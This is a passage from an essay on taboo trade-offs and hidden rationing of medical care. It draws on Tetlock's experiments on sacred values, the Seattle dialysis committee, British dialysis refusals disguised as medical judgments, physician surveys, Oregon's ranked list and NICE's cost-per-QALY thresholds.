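Deciding quickly helps her much less if she is going to refuse. The difference between 5.71 for the slow refusal and 5.14 for the quick one was too small to be statistically reliable, although participants were readier to punish the slow director, for instance by dismissing him. She would do better to keep anyone from noticing that she weighed a life against money. Failing that, she can present the refusal as a choice between patients. When Robert turned Johnny away in favor of another child after long thought,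 he scored 3.33, more than two points lower than when he turned Johnny away to save money. But these were different choices, not two descriptions of the same one, so the comparison shows only what she would gain if people believed her.

Once people see lives on both sides of a choice, an official has reason to deliberate slowly and in public. An official who wanted to minimise outrage would therefore settle the number of machines quickly in a closed meeting in March, then deliberate as solemnly as possible over the choice among patients in October. This would separate the two decisions in the way Calabresi and Bobbitt described.

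Deliberating in public is risky, however, even when the values on both sides are serious. Tetlock's *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000) describes a study of students who favoured abortion rights, opposed them, or felt torn. According to a summary in *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post on the blog Bet On It, the students judged politicians who denied that the issue involved any trade-off, admitted that it did, or explained its philosophical complexity. The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected him, and the other side gave him little credit. He did better only among the deeply ambivalent. Lengthy deliberation therefore probably earns respect only from people who already accept that both values are sacred, and many partisans on abortion do not accept this.

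### Facts that make a calculation unacceptable

The paper's other three experiments are not about selling sacred goods. Two of them are relevant to secrecy because they show how much people's reactions can depend on a single disclosed fact.

In the third experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive who was deciding where to sell home insurance. Fire or burglary damaged 10 per cent of houses each year in three towns and less than 1 per cent in three others. Some students also learned that 85 per cent of the people in the risky towns were Black. Liberals who learned this most strongly supported charging everybody the same price, averaging 6.60 on a 9-point scale, while no other group averaged above 4.94. They were also the angriest when the executive refused to sell in the risky towns. When the risky towns were mostly white, liberals were more willing to let him charge by risk.

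In the fourth experiment, 330 participants played the insurance agent and set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk zone, where the company needed to charge about $1,000 to make a fair profit. Some then learned that 70 per cent of the zone's residents were Black, and could change their price. Of 52 liberals, 27 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average and everyone else by $22. Liberals who had priced by risk before learning the zone's racial makeup also expressed more interest in attending events such as a rally for racial equality.

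Many liberals were willing to use fire risk to set insurance prices until they learned the racial make-up of the zones and saw whom the prices would hurt, although the risk itself had not changed. An insurer could therefore publish its entire price formula and still avoid most of the anger, as long as nobody published the zones' racial make-up.

In the fifth experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 225 students about alternative histories of the life of Jesus, such as one in which Joseph leaves Mary and Jesus grows up with a different personality. Christian fundamentalists averaged 5.40 on an outrage scale, compared with 3.31 when they judged the same kind of reasoning about ordinary people. The experiment didn't involve money, so market prices are only one of the things that can provoke this reaction. In each case, people reject a style of reasoning they accept in ordinary life when somebody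 applies it to what they hold sacred.

### Fiske and Tetlock's list of coping strategies

The reason why money offends in some settings and not in others is the subject of the theory behind Fiske and Tetlock's earlier paper. They hold that people everywhere organise their dealings with one another by four models:

- Communal sharing: members of a group give what they can and take what they need, as families do.
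- Authority ranking: people defer to those above them, as soldiers do.
- Equality matching: people take turns or return like for like, as in a car pool or in one person, one vote.
- Market pricing: people compare everything by a ratio, usually a price.

Each culture has its own rules about which model governs which part of life. A trade-off becomes taboo when people apply the wrong model, and Fiske and Tetlock predict that the worst offence is to apply market pricing to something governed by communal sharing. Paying for a kidney should therefore offend more than bribing a general, which should offend more than offering your dinner host cash instead of a return invitation. Moves in the opposite direction, such as a shopkeeper giving bread to a hungry neighbour, rarely offend.

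Officials cannot avoid the offensive moves, because budgets are finite. Fiske and Tetlock list the ways in which they protect themselves:

- Concealment. They cite Calabresi on secrecy here, and observe that few people could name the committees that allocate organs or decide how much to spend on making air travel safer.
- Obfuscation. Officials appeal to values that everyone shares. One of their illustrations is a workplace safety agency that announces it "would never put a price tag on life", although it does accept some deaths in order to spare businesses the cost of regulation.
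- Decision avoidance. When secrecy fails, officials delay or pass the decision to someone else, as participants did in Tetlock and Boettger's simulation of drug approval.
- Demagoguery. Politicians out of office accuse the government of trading blood for oil, or lives for money.

Demagoguery, unlike the rest, exposes trade-offs instead of hiding them. Opposition politicians gain by publicising a taboo trade-off. Once they win office, they face the same budget, and the next opposition can do the same to them. This resembles the cycle in *Tragic Choices*, except that Fiske and Tetlock identify someone with a motive to point out the neglected value.

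Fiske and Tetlock also explain how concealment of a trade-off can last. If two parties expect to alternate in power, neither wants to inflame voters over a trade-off that it will soon have to make itself. The parties may therefore tacitly agree to leave such matters to judges, regulators and commissions that few voters watch. Their example of delegation is the commission that Congress created to close military bases, because elected members find it very hard to impose large losses on particular towns. On this account, concealment should last longest where the main parties take turns in government. A party that expects never to hold office has nothing to lose by exposing the trade-off, so concealment should be least durable where such a party exists.

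This part of the paper rests mostly on examples. Fiske and Tetlock did not count how often officials use each strategy or compare agencies that hide their trade-offs with agencies that publish them. They do not recommend the strategies, and instead propose that a committee openly work out at least one solution under each of the four models and then combine them. To allocate organs, the committee might appeal for gifts, set a cost-benefit threshold for eligibility, hold a lottery among those who qualify, and give priority to donors' families.

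### Does a new label work?

Fiske and Tetlock did not list relabelling among the defences, but later experiments suggest that it is one of the more effective ones. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviewed research in which people condemned taboo trade-offs but often went along with them once someone presented them as routine or tragic.

Earlier research gives an idea of how many people change their minds. In a chapter summarised by the blog Bet On It, about 90 per cent of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Tetlock asked them why, then altered the proposals to meet their objections. The poor would get vouchers, everybody would have a high guaranteed income, and the government would already have tried every alternative to a market. After these changes, 60 per cent were still opposed. About a third of the opponents had therefore changed their minds, though the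 blog post takes the 60 per cent as proof that most people are impossible to please. These respondents were reacting to improvements in the proposal itself, not just in how it was described.

In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) described the same practice to 101 students and varied only the justification. Catholic churches in the United States that could not keep up with requests for Masses sent some of the requests, with part of the donation, to priests in India. One group read that everyone belongs to God's community and that God does not mind who says the Mass, another read that the Church was matching supply with demand, and a third read no justification. Distress averaged 2.81 with the communal justification, 3.78 with the commercial one and 4.00 with none. The commercial justification did not measurably increase distress, presumably because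 the students had already recognised the practice as outsourcing.

The researchers then asked 242 adults about a company that had lost $50 million on a failed product and planned to recover the money by raising the price of a popular one. When a drug company said it needed the money for research that would benefit everyone, distress averaged 4.61, compared with 5.56 when it said it needed the money for record profits. For a software company, distress averaged 4.53 with either justification. In a further study, a communal justification reduced distress over the price of a cholesterol drug but not over that of an anti-wrinkle drug. So a communal justification helps only where people think need should govern the price, which is also where a seller has the most reason to hide a profit motive.

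These justifications could all be true. A company that raises its prices may spend some of the money on research and pay some to investors, and it can choose which to mention. This makes the technique harder to object to than a doctor's false statement that a treatment would be futile. Two real cases suggest that companies know the choice of justification matters. McGraw and colleagues report that Abbott Laboratories held off a threatened boycott by explaining that its price increases would fund new research, while Genentech faced anger over a $100,000 cancer drug after an executive said the price reflected the value of innovation. The companies differed in many other ways, so these cases illustrate the experiments more than they confirm them.

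The effect of a justification also depends on what else people are thinking about. In a repeat of the outsourced-prayer study, participants read while keeping in mind either an easy string or a hard one of eight different digits. The gap between the communal and commercial justifications was 0.61 points with the easy string and 1.50 points with the hard one. In another study, McGraw and colleagues got some adults thinking about persuasion by having them plan how to talk a busy friend into helping with a dull task. The drug company's talk of research then distressed these adults about as much as its talk of profits (5.29 against 5.21). Among adults who had planned something else, talk of research caused less distress than talk of profits (4.97 against 5.86).

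If these two results are right, relabelling works best on a distracted public and stops working once people ask why an official chose those words. But both results only narrowly pass the usual test of statistical significance. For the digit study, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it implies one of about 0.04. Both studies need repeating with more participants before officials or their critics rely on them.

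### Protected values under questioning

People who accept a trade-off under another name may never have held the value as firmly as they said. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested this in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* They define a protected value as one that a person refuses to sacrifice even slightly, however large the benefit. It resembles a sacred value, but depends on what an individual says rather than what a community declares.

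In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as taking organs from dying patients without consent or exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. In 57 per cent of cases, the students said the action was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would make it acceptable. They thought of one for about half of these protected values, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of them.

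In a later experiment with a better comparison, some participants tried to think of exceptions to only half of the values on a list. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent in that half and stayed at 46 or 47 per cent in the other. After admitting an exception to one value, people still seem to call the next one absolute until somebody asks about it.

People often found it acceptable to sacrifice one protected value for another. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, for example famine relief or cancer surgery for the poor. In about two-thirds of the cases where both programmes were protected, participants saw nothing immoral in cutting either one to spare the other. This agrees with the mild reaction to tragic trade-offs in the story about the two boys. Some participants denied that they had to choose. They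 said that such choices "can always be avoided" in 23 per cent of conflicts between protected values and 12 per cent of other conflicts.

Reducing the risk had a larger effect than argument. In the sixth experiment, participants judged a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, for instance by killing one in every million people who ate it or by wiping out a wild plant. Participants who said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm at all still approved it in 43 per cent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in about 8 per cent when the chance was 1 in 10. They may have treated a tiny probability as zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in their last experiment. People were again more willing to accept the smaller harm, one occurrence rather than 125.

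Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This fits the results on small risks better than the results on questioning, where most people kept most of their values. On these figures, reasoning with the public would persuade a minority to accept open trade-offs.

Baron and Leshner asked people in private about their own values and didn't ask them to judge a hospital director, so their findings also do little to solve the official's problem. A person might accept a 1 in 10 million risk of death on a questionnaire and still distrust an official who spent a month working out what such a death would cost. But the results do suggest another way to describe the decision. If an official calls the consequence of a budget cut a slight increase in risk, people who would never trade a life for money may not object.

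### Beyond American campuses

Most of these participants were American students or people who answered web surveys, and they reacted to invented cases. About 28 people read each version of the story about Johnny. The reversal between taboo and tragic choices was strong and is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single story about a child who needed a liver, and it needs repeating with other stories and in other countries. Participants only had to say whether they would dismiss Robert or give up a Saturday for the organ-donation campaign, not do it. Some may have exaggerated their outrage to look good. Tetlock and colleagues discuss this possibility and reply that their theory predicts public displays of outrage, which is reasonable but makes sincere and feigned outrage hard to tell apart.

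People seem to pay extra for weddings and funerals to avoid comparing money with love. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues found that people shopping for these occasions chose more expensive items over cheaper ones they found equally appealing, looked less for lower prices, and were less willing to haggle.

Fiske and Tetlock rely on anthropology for evidence from other societies. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, mourners may buy a sheep or a goat to offer at a funeral. The officiants who receive the animals may eat or breed them but must not sell them. When one officiant needed cash and sold some, everyone feared that he would suffer supernatural punishment, possibly death. The Tiv of northern Nigeria respected a man who traded food for cattle or brass rods and scorned one who traded cattle for food, which people did only when they could not otherwise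 feed starving dependants.

Different societies refuse to price very different things. According to Fiske and Tetlock, people in nineteenth-century West Africa commonly discussed how many brass rods to exchange for a slave or a wife, but asking the price of a millet field would have been ridiculous. Forbidding some exchanges, and getting angry at those who make them, seems much more widespread than any particular prohibition. But these are field observations, and the story of the officiant is a single remembered incident, so we cannot tell from them whether a Tiv elder would think worse of a man for hesitating over a forbidden exchange, as Americans thought worse of Robert.

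Prohibitions also change over time within one country. During the American Civil War a wealthy man could pay somebody else to serve in his place, and in 1863 an official could state the price openly. Tetlock and colleagues note that paying for a substitute had become unacceptable by the First World War. An official who wanted to spare the sons of the rich in 1917 would have had to describe the policy as something else.

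## Hidden rationing in medicine

In the 1960s, doctors in the United States and Britain faced a choice similar to that of Robert, the fictional hospital director in Tetlock's experiment. Dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive, but there were far too few machines. In Seattle, a committee of citizens compared patients' merits and chose who would be treated. In Britain, doctors chose, and they often told the patients they rejected that dialysis would not suit them. The Seattle committee lasted about ten years, while the British practice survived into the 1990s.

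### The Seattle committee

Early kidney machines helped only people whose kidneys were likely to recover, because each connection destroyed an artery and a vein. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, avoided this damage with a tube that stayed in the patient's arm. In March 1960 a surgeon fitted one to Clyde Shields, a 39-year-old machinist, who lived another eleven years. The centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines and could treat about nine people, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*.

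The centre's leaders thought doctors alone should not choose the patients. The county medical society therefore appointed a committee of seven unpaid, anonymous members: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The medical team advised them to reject children and anyone over 45. The members also excluded people from other states, and asked not to be told the candidates' names. They considered a lottery at their first meeting but decided instead to weigh age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

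In November 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described in *Life* magazine the discussions of the Seattle committee that chose patients for dialysis. In one, the members had two places for five candidates and assumed the other three would die within weeks. The housewife suggested that a chemist and an accountant were the best educated and could do the most for society. The banker replied that both men had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden nobody. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign he could endure the treatment, and the lawyer answered that it might instead help him endure an early death. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. The members had agreed to consider wealth and faith, but not whether either should count for or against a candidate.

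By 1965, when NBC broadcast a documentary about the centre, patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the sum for a young milkman. Another patient, who had passed the medical screening, the committee and the test of means, told NBC that the centre had rejected two or three people who applied when he did. He did not know whether they were rejected for medical or psychological reasons or because they could not guarantee the $30,000.

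Most critics attacked the committee's standards. In a 1967 law review article, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of applying a suburban, middle-class idea of worth, and called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They found no perfect criterion, but preferred every alternative they considered to judging social worth case by case. Fewer people asked why Seattle had only three machines. One who did was the housewife on the committee, who told NBC that nobody should have to decide who lives when the remedy is "a mechanical thing" that already works.

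### What Congress paid for

Senators Vance Hartke of Indiana and Henry Jackson of Washington took up her point. Hartke contrasted the shortage with the billions Americans spent on cosmetics and appliances, and Jackson cited the Seattle committee as proof that the country could do better. The New York Review of Books presents the 1972 law as the result of this reaction.

Publicity made the shortage embarrassing, but it might not have been enough to secure the law without lobbying and a political bargain. The committee that chose patients had stopped doing so in 1971, when state funds, insurance and donations became enough to treat every suitable patient whom doctors referred. Kidney specialists had also lobbied for years. One patient underwent dialysis in front of a House committee, in a demonstration that ended early when his heart rhythm became dangerous. Senator Russell Long had just lost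 a provision on prescription drugs and, as Sanford recounts, demanded the kidney provision in return. President Nixon signed the law on 30 October 1972.

The law extended Medicare to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure, at any age, if they or their parents had a sufficient work record. The table gives Sanford's figures for what followed and the cost per patient calculated from them.

| Year | Patients | Cost to Medicare | Cost in 1974 dollars | Per patient in 1974 dollars |
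|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 16,000 | $229 million | $229 million | $14,300 |
| 1988 | 135,000 | $3 billion | $1.3 billion | $9,600 |
| 2007 | 437,000 | $23.9 billion | $5.7 billion | $13,000 |

After inflation, Medicare paid slightly less per patient in 2007 than in 1974, so the growth in spending came from the number of patients. In 1966 a federal committee had predicted fewer than 40 suitable new patients per million people each year. By 2009 the figure was about 400, and people over 75 were the fastest-growing group. An ageing population presumably explains part of the increase, but doctors had also changed their minds about who was suitable. Seattle's first patients were between 18 and 45 and had no other serious illness. Once machines were plentiful, doctors accepted children, old people and patients with heart disease or diabetes. The shortage of machines had done much to shape their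 earlier idea of medical suitability, whether or not they realised it.

The same law contained a limit that attracted much less attention. It opened Medicare to disabled people under 65, but only after they had been entitled to disability insurance for 24 months. Kidney patients had to wait only until their third month of treatment. James Mongan, then on the staff of the Senate Finance Committee, recalled the 24-month wait as a "Darwinian cost-cutting mechanism" because, he said, half of the disabled people subject to it died before their cover began. He gave that figure from memory, and many of them would have died even with cover. But the wait saved Congress a great deal of money without anyone having to choose between patients, so journalists had no such choices to observe.

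Mongan also recalled that many in Congress saw the kidney programme as a trial for wider insurance against catastrophic illness. The programme's cost helped to discourage them, and no other disease has received a programme of its own.

### How a British budget became a medical opinion

In 1982 Britain started treating 29.5 new kidney patients per million people, while France, West Germany and Italy each started between 37.9 and 47.3. Britain had 159.8 patients per million on treatment in total, and the other three had between 234.5 and 250. Halper (1985), in *Life and Death in a Welfare State*, reports that the shortfall fell almost entirely on people who were over 45 or had a complicating illness such as diabetes. Spain, a poorer country, took on more new patients than Britain, and Greece and Portugal, also poorer, took on almost as many, so poverty does not explain the difference. Halper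 estimated that treating virtually everyone might have cost less than £10 a year per taxpayer.

No official rule set an age limit for dialysis, and accounts of the unofficial one differ. In 1966 Stanley Shaldon, a leading London specialist, listed being over 55 as a reason to exclude a patient. A critic who had emigrated to the United States titled his 1982 article "Over 50 and uraemic equals death". According to the New York Review of Books, health authorities restricted investment because they thought dialysis did little for people over 65. A patient of 58 might have been too old in one city and young enough in another. The North West Thames region treated patients at almost three times the rate of Wessex.

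In Halper's account, a decision about money turned into a series of opinions about patients. The Ministry of Health saw in the early 1960s that dialysis was reliable, life-saving and expensive, and decided to introduce it on a small scale. It could not easily defend that decision to doctors or Parliament on cost, so it sought advice from committees of eminent physicians, who recommended a few good units in teaching hospitals. Halper does not question the physicians' integrity. They cared about the quality of the units and gave little thought to how many patients would go without dialysis.

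In 1971 the government transferred the units to regional health authorities without special money for expansion. The regions increased treatment by about 8 per cent a year, because faster growth would have meant taking money from other services. Since officials set the budget and doctors selected the patients, each could point to the other's role, and nobody had to decide that a particular group of patients should die.

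The budget also affected the kind of treatment on offer, which did much to make the refusals look medical. Hospital dialysis was expensive, so Britain relied on transplants and on machines in patients' homes. People who dialysed at home needed a suitable house, a helpful family and some self-discipline. UK Kidney History's *Starting and stopping dialysis*, an account by a kidney specialist who worked through the period, quotes Shaldon's description of the best candidates as married, with young children, a sedentary job, private transport and a telephone. This is close to the Seattle committee's idea of a deserving patient, but in Britain a doctor could give a clinical reason for preferring such people. A widower in a rented room was a poor candidate for home dialysis, though he might have done well in a hospital unit if a place had been available.

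Many patients never reached a kidney specialist because they needed a referral and didn't get one. A general practitioner might identify only one such patient in ten years. In one study, a general practitioner who was shown sixteen hypothetical patients guessed that a kidney unit would probably accept none of them, although the shortage had not been that severe for many years. A hospital consultant in the same study said that he had always referred patients on merit, but had judged their merit himself. These doctors were rationing treatment before patients reached a unit, sometimes by rules that the units had already dropped.

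Patients who did reach a unit might be told that they were "not medically suitable" when, according to UK Kidney History, the usual reason for turning them away was that the unit was full. They could not appeal. A. J. Wing, a specialist, told *The Times* in 1980 that some doctors had to lie to older patients, for instance by saying that their hearts could not stand the strain. He said they did this partly to make the patients more comfortable and "partly to make ourselves more comfortable".

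Even if these were honest clinical judgments, two studies that Halper cites suggest that they depended heavily on which doctor made them. In one, 25 British kidney specialists each had to reject 10 of 40 hypothetical patients. They all agreed on only 13, all acceptances, and six of the patients they rejected most often were modelled on real people whom doctors had treated successfully. In the other, eight Glasgow doctors classified 100 hypothetical patients and all agreed on 32. If a patient's survival depended so much on which doctor read the file, "unsuitable" was a poor description of the patient. Real decisions may have varied less, though, because a description on paper omits much that a doctor learns in person.

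Some doctors, in turn, disguised costs to get round the limit. In the early 1980s a new method allowed patients to dialyse through the lining of the abdomen, using bags of fluid instead of a machine. When hospitals noticed the cost of the bags, specialists asked general practitioners to prescribe them, which moved the expense to another budget. Officials tried to stop this and failed.

The practice declined slowly, under pressure from patients' groups, newspapers and television. A survey published in 1990 estimated that about 80 new patients per million needed treatment each year, more than twice as many as the health service was accepting, and the health minister at the time suggested aiming for 40. By 2025 about 150 per million were starting treatment each year. Doctors now routinely accept older and diabetic patients whom their predecessors would have called unsuitable, which is good evidence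 that many patients were refused for lack of money. It doesn't prove that every refusal was wrong, because treatment has since improved and dialysis still brings some frail patients more suffering than benefit. Most British units now offer frail patients the option of care without dialysis.

### Refusals that leave no record

People know about the rationing in Seattle because a reporter attended the committee's meetings, and about the rationing in Britain because specialists complained in public and a European registry allowed comparisons between countries. Where doctors stay silent and nobody collects comparable figures, historians may find no evidence of rationing.

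British death certificates could conceal the refusal of dialysis. Officials counted more than 3,000 deaths a year from permanent kidney failure in England and Wales, and another 2,000 from unspecified kidney failure. But Halper reports that doctors frequently certified such deaths as heart disease, stroke or a lung infection. If a doctor never referred a 62-year-old woman for treatment, and her certificate gave heart disease as the cause of death, no record would show that she had gone without dialysis.

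Case histories are therefore a biased sample. They include only rationing that was exposed, so they probably make disguise look more likely to fail than it is, and they cannot be used to estimate how common hidden rationing is. Comparing places helps somewhat, because a gap like the one between North West Thames and Wessex needs explaining even if nobody admits to rationing. But the gap does not show which patients lost out, and some of it may reflect real differences in disease. Researchers can also ask doctors in confidence what they do.

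### What doctors admit

*Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians* (Sheeler, Mundell and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest of the surveys discussed here. The researchers wrote to 3,872 randomly selected US doctors in 2012 and received 2,541 replies. Without using the word "ration", they asked how often in the past six months the doctors had held back any of ten services because of its cost to the health system, even though it would have been best for the patient. Of the doctors, 53.1 per cent had done so at least once. They had most often held back prescription drugs (48.3 per cent) and MRI scans (44.5 per cent). Among doctors to whom the question applied, about 11 per cent had held back a referral to intensive care and 8 per cent a referral for dialysis.

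Doctors' principles were a poor guide to their behaviour. Of the 1,302 who strongly disagreed that they should sometimes deny patients costly but useful care to help others in greater need, 48 per cent had withheld something because of cost.

Sheeler and colleagues also varied the wording of one statement at random. Eighty-eight per cent of doctors agreed when it described a responsibility for "wise financial resource stewardship", 81 per cent when it described promoting "cost consciousness", and 22 per cent when it described a responsibility "to ration". Relabelling had a similar effect on students in Tetlock's work. But the three phrases don't mean quite the same thing. A good steward might only avoid waste, so some doctors could consistently accept stewardship and reject rationing.

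*Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (de Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues, 2021) reports a more recent survey that covered concealment directly. Of the 1,139 hospital doctors in internal medicine invited to take part, 203 (18 per cent) completed the questionnaire. Of these, 64 per cent had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective one was available. Among the 136 doctors who were then asked about disclosure, 24 per cent said they never told the patient. Because the response rate was low, these figures may be quite wrong for Dutch doctors as a whole. Doctors who cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond, and those with the most to hide less likely.

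The Dutch paper cites an earlier European estimate that 56.3 per cent of doctors ration at the bedside. The three results are close, although the surveys asked different questions. Doctors in poorer countries report more frequent rationing. *A survey of Ethiopian physicians’ experiences of bedside rationing* found that 39 to 47 per cent of doctors used each of the five most common methods daily or weekly. These methods included limiting hospital drugs and providing the second-best treatment.

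None of these surveys measured how much the patients lost. Prescribing a drug that is almost as good at a tenth of the price counts as rationing, and so does letting a patient die to save money. The American answers on dialysis and intensive care suggest that the milder kind is much more common. But the surveys can miss rationing that doctors don't recognise as rationing. A consultant who has come to believe that 60 is too old for dialysis would truthfully answer that he has never withheld it because of cost.

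### Oregon's ranked list

Oregon tried to make its limits on medical care public. In 1989 the state legislature planned to offer Medicaid to more poor people by paying for fewer treatments. A commission would rank pairs of conditions and treatments by importance, and legislators would fund the list from the top until the money ran out. Anyone could then see which treatments the state would not cover.

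The ranking needed more judgment than its designers had hoped. An early draft relied on cost-effectiveness and placed some minor procedures, such as capping teeth, above surgery for appendicitis. Capping a tooth does little for a patient, but it can be cheap enough to score well per dollar. The commissioners reordered the list by their own sense of what mattered. Federal officials rejected the plan in 1992, saying it discriminated against disabled people, and approved a revised version the following year. The final list was public, but readers could not easily tell how much of an item's rank came from evidence and how much from the commissioners' discretion.

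A published list also leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. If a patient's condition falls just below the coverage line and a similar one falls just above it, a sympathetic doctor has a reason to record the covered one. Oregon's list governed only Medicaid, so the legislators were choosing limits for other people, and most of the taxpayers who paid for the program were not bound by them either. Fleck's *Just Health Care Rationing* quotes an article on the Oregon plan that defines rationing as withholding useful services from "some elements of the population".

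### England's published price

In England, the published limit is a price per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which new medicines to buy. Its committees estimate how much more a medicine costs than existing treatment for each additional QALY it provides. For more than two decades the standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026, NICE (2026) announced that a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 had taken effect. A drug that costs £66,000 more than the current treatment and gives the average patient two more QALYs costs £33,000 per additional QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one.

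Officials who work to a published limit can give the real reason for refusing a treatment. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NICE accepted in draft guidance that a twice-yearly injection prevents HIV better than the pills already in use, but rejected it as poor value. People who wanted the injection could then dispute the price or the calculation, whereas the patients to whom Wing's colleagues lied could dispute only the state of their own hearts.

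The standard range has several exceptions. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the standard one, because companies find it hard to develop and test medicines for so few patients. It can also accept higher prices for the most severe diseases, for some cures and for diseases that involve large health inequalities. The exceptions and the reasons for them are public, but they mean that a year of healthy life has several official prices in England, depending on the disease.

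The 2026 increase had little to do with patients' needs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links it to trade negotiations, and notes that NICE had not formally raised the range since its creation in 1999. NICE said the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy". The blogger occamresearch complained in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* that nobody had based the change on a review of opportunity cost, meaning the care the NHS gives up when it spends on new medicines. NICE replies that in a tax-funded service an elected government should decide how much to spend. That is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it does not explain why the value placed on a year of life rose by £5,000 in 2026.

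The opportunity cost remains the hardest part of the trade-off to see. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the NHS could spend 25 per cent more on new medicines. The manufacturers' association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). If the money comes from a fixed budget, other patients will wait longer or see a nurse less often. They will not know that spending on new medicines was the reason, and the manufacturers have no motive to count them.

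Officials can also affect who gets treatment without changing the threshold. In 2026 NICE adopted a new way of converting patients' answers about pain, mobility and mood into QALYs. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns that this could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it. Lamb writes for the manufacturers' association, which has an interest in higher scores. NICE planned a public consultation, so the change was not secret, but a patient who lost a medicine because of it would have to understand a scoring model to find out why.

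The threshold covers only a small part of what the NHS does. NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year, which implies about seven refusals. Most limits on care must therefore arise elsewhere, in waiting lists, staffing and referrals. De Ruijter and colleagues observe that the NHS still leaves many rationing decisions to clinicians at the bedside, and NICE's openness about medicines does not help a patient learn why her doctor did not refer her.

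### Discretion or public rules

In *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care*, the sociologist David Mechanic argued that doctors should keep most of this discretion. He accepted that a central authority must set broad limits, and that it could often judge the scientific evidence better than a doctor relying on experience, but he objected to detailed rules about patients. People with the same diagnosis differ in their other illnesses, their circumstances and their wishes, and a doctor learns about these differences gradually and adjusts the treatment. A rule against dialysis after 65 would exclude an otherwise healthy woman of 66 and admit a man of 64 with advanced cancer. Medical knowledge also changes faster than regulations.

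Discretion also causes less conflict. Halper found that most rejected British patients accepted the decision without protest. Orentlicher also cites reduced conflict in his defence of "futility", which Francis reviews. Discretion may also be kinder, since a dying patient might find it easier to hear that treatment would not work than that his country will not pay for it.

The British record casts doubt on the safeguards Mechanic proposed. He wanted grievance procedures, review by other doctors and the threat of malpractice suits to deter wrongful refusals. But a patient cannot complain about a refusal if she believes no treatment would have helped her. Doctors' discretion also favored patients who were suspicious or persistent. Doctors told Halper that they sometimes reversed a decision when the patient protested, so those who trusted their doctors most were the most likely to go without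 treatment. Concealment brings social peace, but this is a serious drawback.

The philosopher Fleck argues that citizens should set the limits on medical care through informed public discussion. He begins with Michael, a baby born in 1984 who could not digest food and lived on intravenous feeding. After six months the hospital had spent $250,000 on his care and had not been paid. An administrator told his doctor that if Michael stayed, the emergency room would have to turn away poor patients unless their lives were in danger. If he moved to a nursing home, the state would not pay for the feeding and he would die within two weeks. Fleck argues that neither the doctor nor the administrator should decide such a case privately. He considers it a question of justice, and says the public has a stake in it because it pays for medical research, training and hospitals.

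The philosopher Paul Menzel argued that British patients had in effect already consented to the limits on dialysis, because they had supported the health service and the governments that ran it. The New York Review of Books asked why, in that case, the doctors needed to hide the reason. The question is hard to answer, because people cannot agree to a limit that nobody has mentioned, even if they may well agree in advance to one that will someday count against them.

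Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, did not expect citizens to agree on principles, so they set conditions for a fair process. Those who limit care should publish their decisions and reasons. Fair-minded people should be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs within a budget. Patients should be able to appeal, and somebody should enforce the other conditions. British dialysis in 1980 met none of these conditions. NICE does much better, but it is doubtful that the 2026 increase in what the health service will pay to extend a life meets the second condition, because a trade deal is an odd reason for the change.

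But publicity does not guarantee fairness. The patients whom Seattle's reporters made famous received almost unlimited funding, while disabled people who got no press attention waited two years for insurance. Oregon's public list applied mainly to the poor. If voters respond to the refusals they happen to see, open rationing may only move the cuts to where fewer people will notice them.

Mechanic and Fleck disagree less than they appear to. Mechanic accepted public limits on what the system provides, and Fleck was willing to let experts decide where citizens had openly given them the power. A health service could give both much of what they argued for by publishing its budget limits, leaving doctors to choose within them, and requiring doctors who refuse treatment because of cost to say so. Doctors would keep their flexibility but lose the comfort that Wing described. In the Dutch survey,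 73 per cent of doctors agreed that doctors who withhold a treatment as too expensive should tell the patient why. Of the doctors asked about their own practice, 12 per cent said they always did so.

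## Statistical and identified lives

Reporters made Seattle's kidney patients famous, but the disabled Americans who died waiting for Medicare are known mainly from one official's estimate. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling, who described this kind of contrast in 1968. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with small change. But if Massachusetts hospitals get worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients die, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

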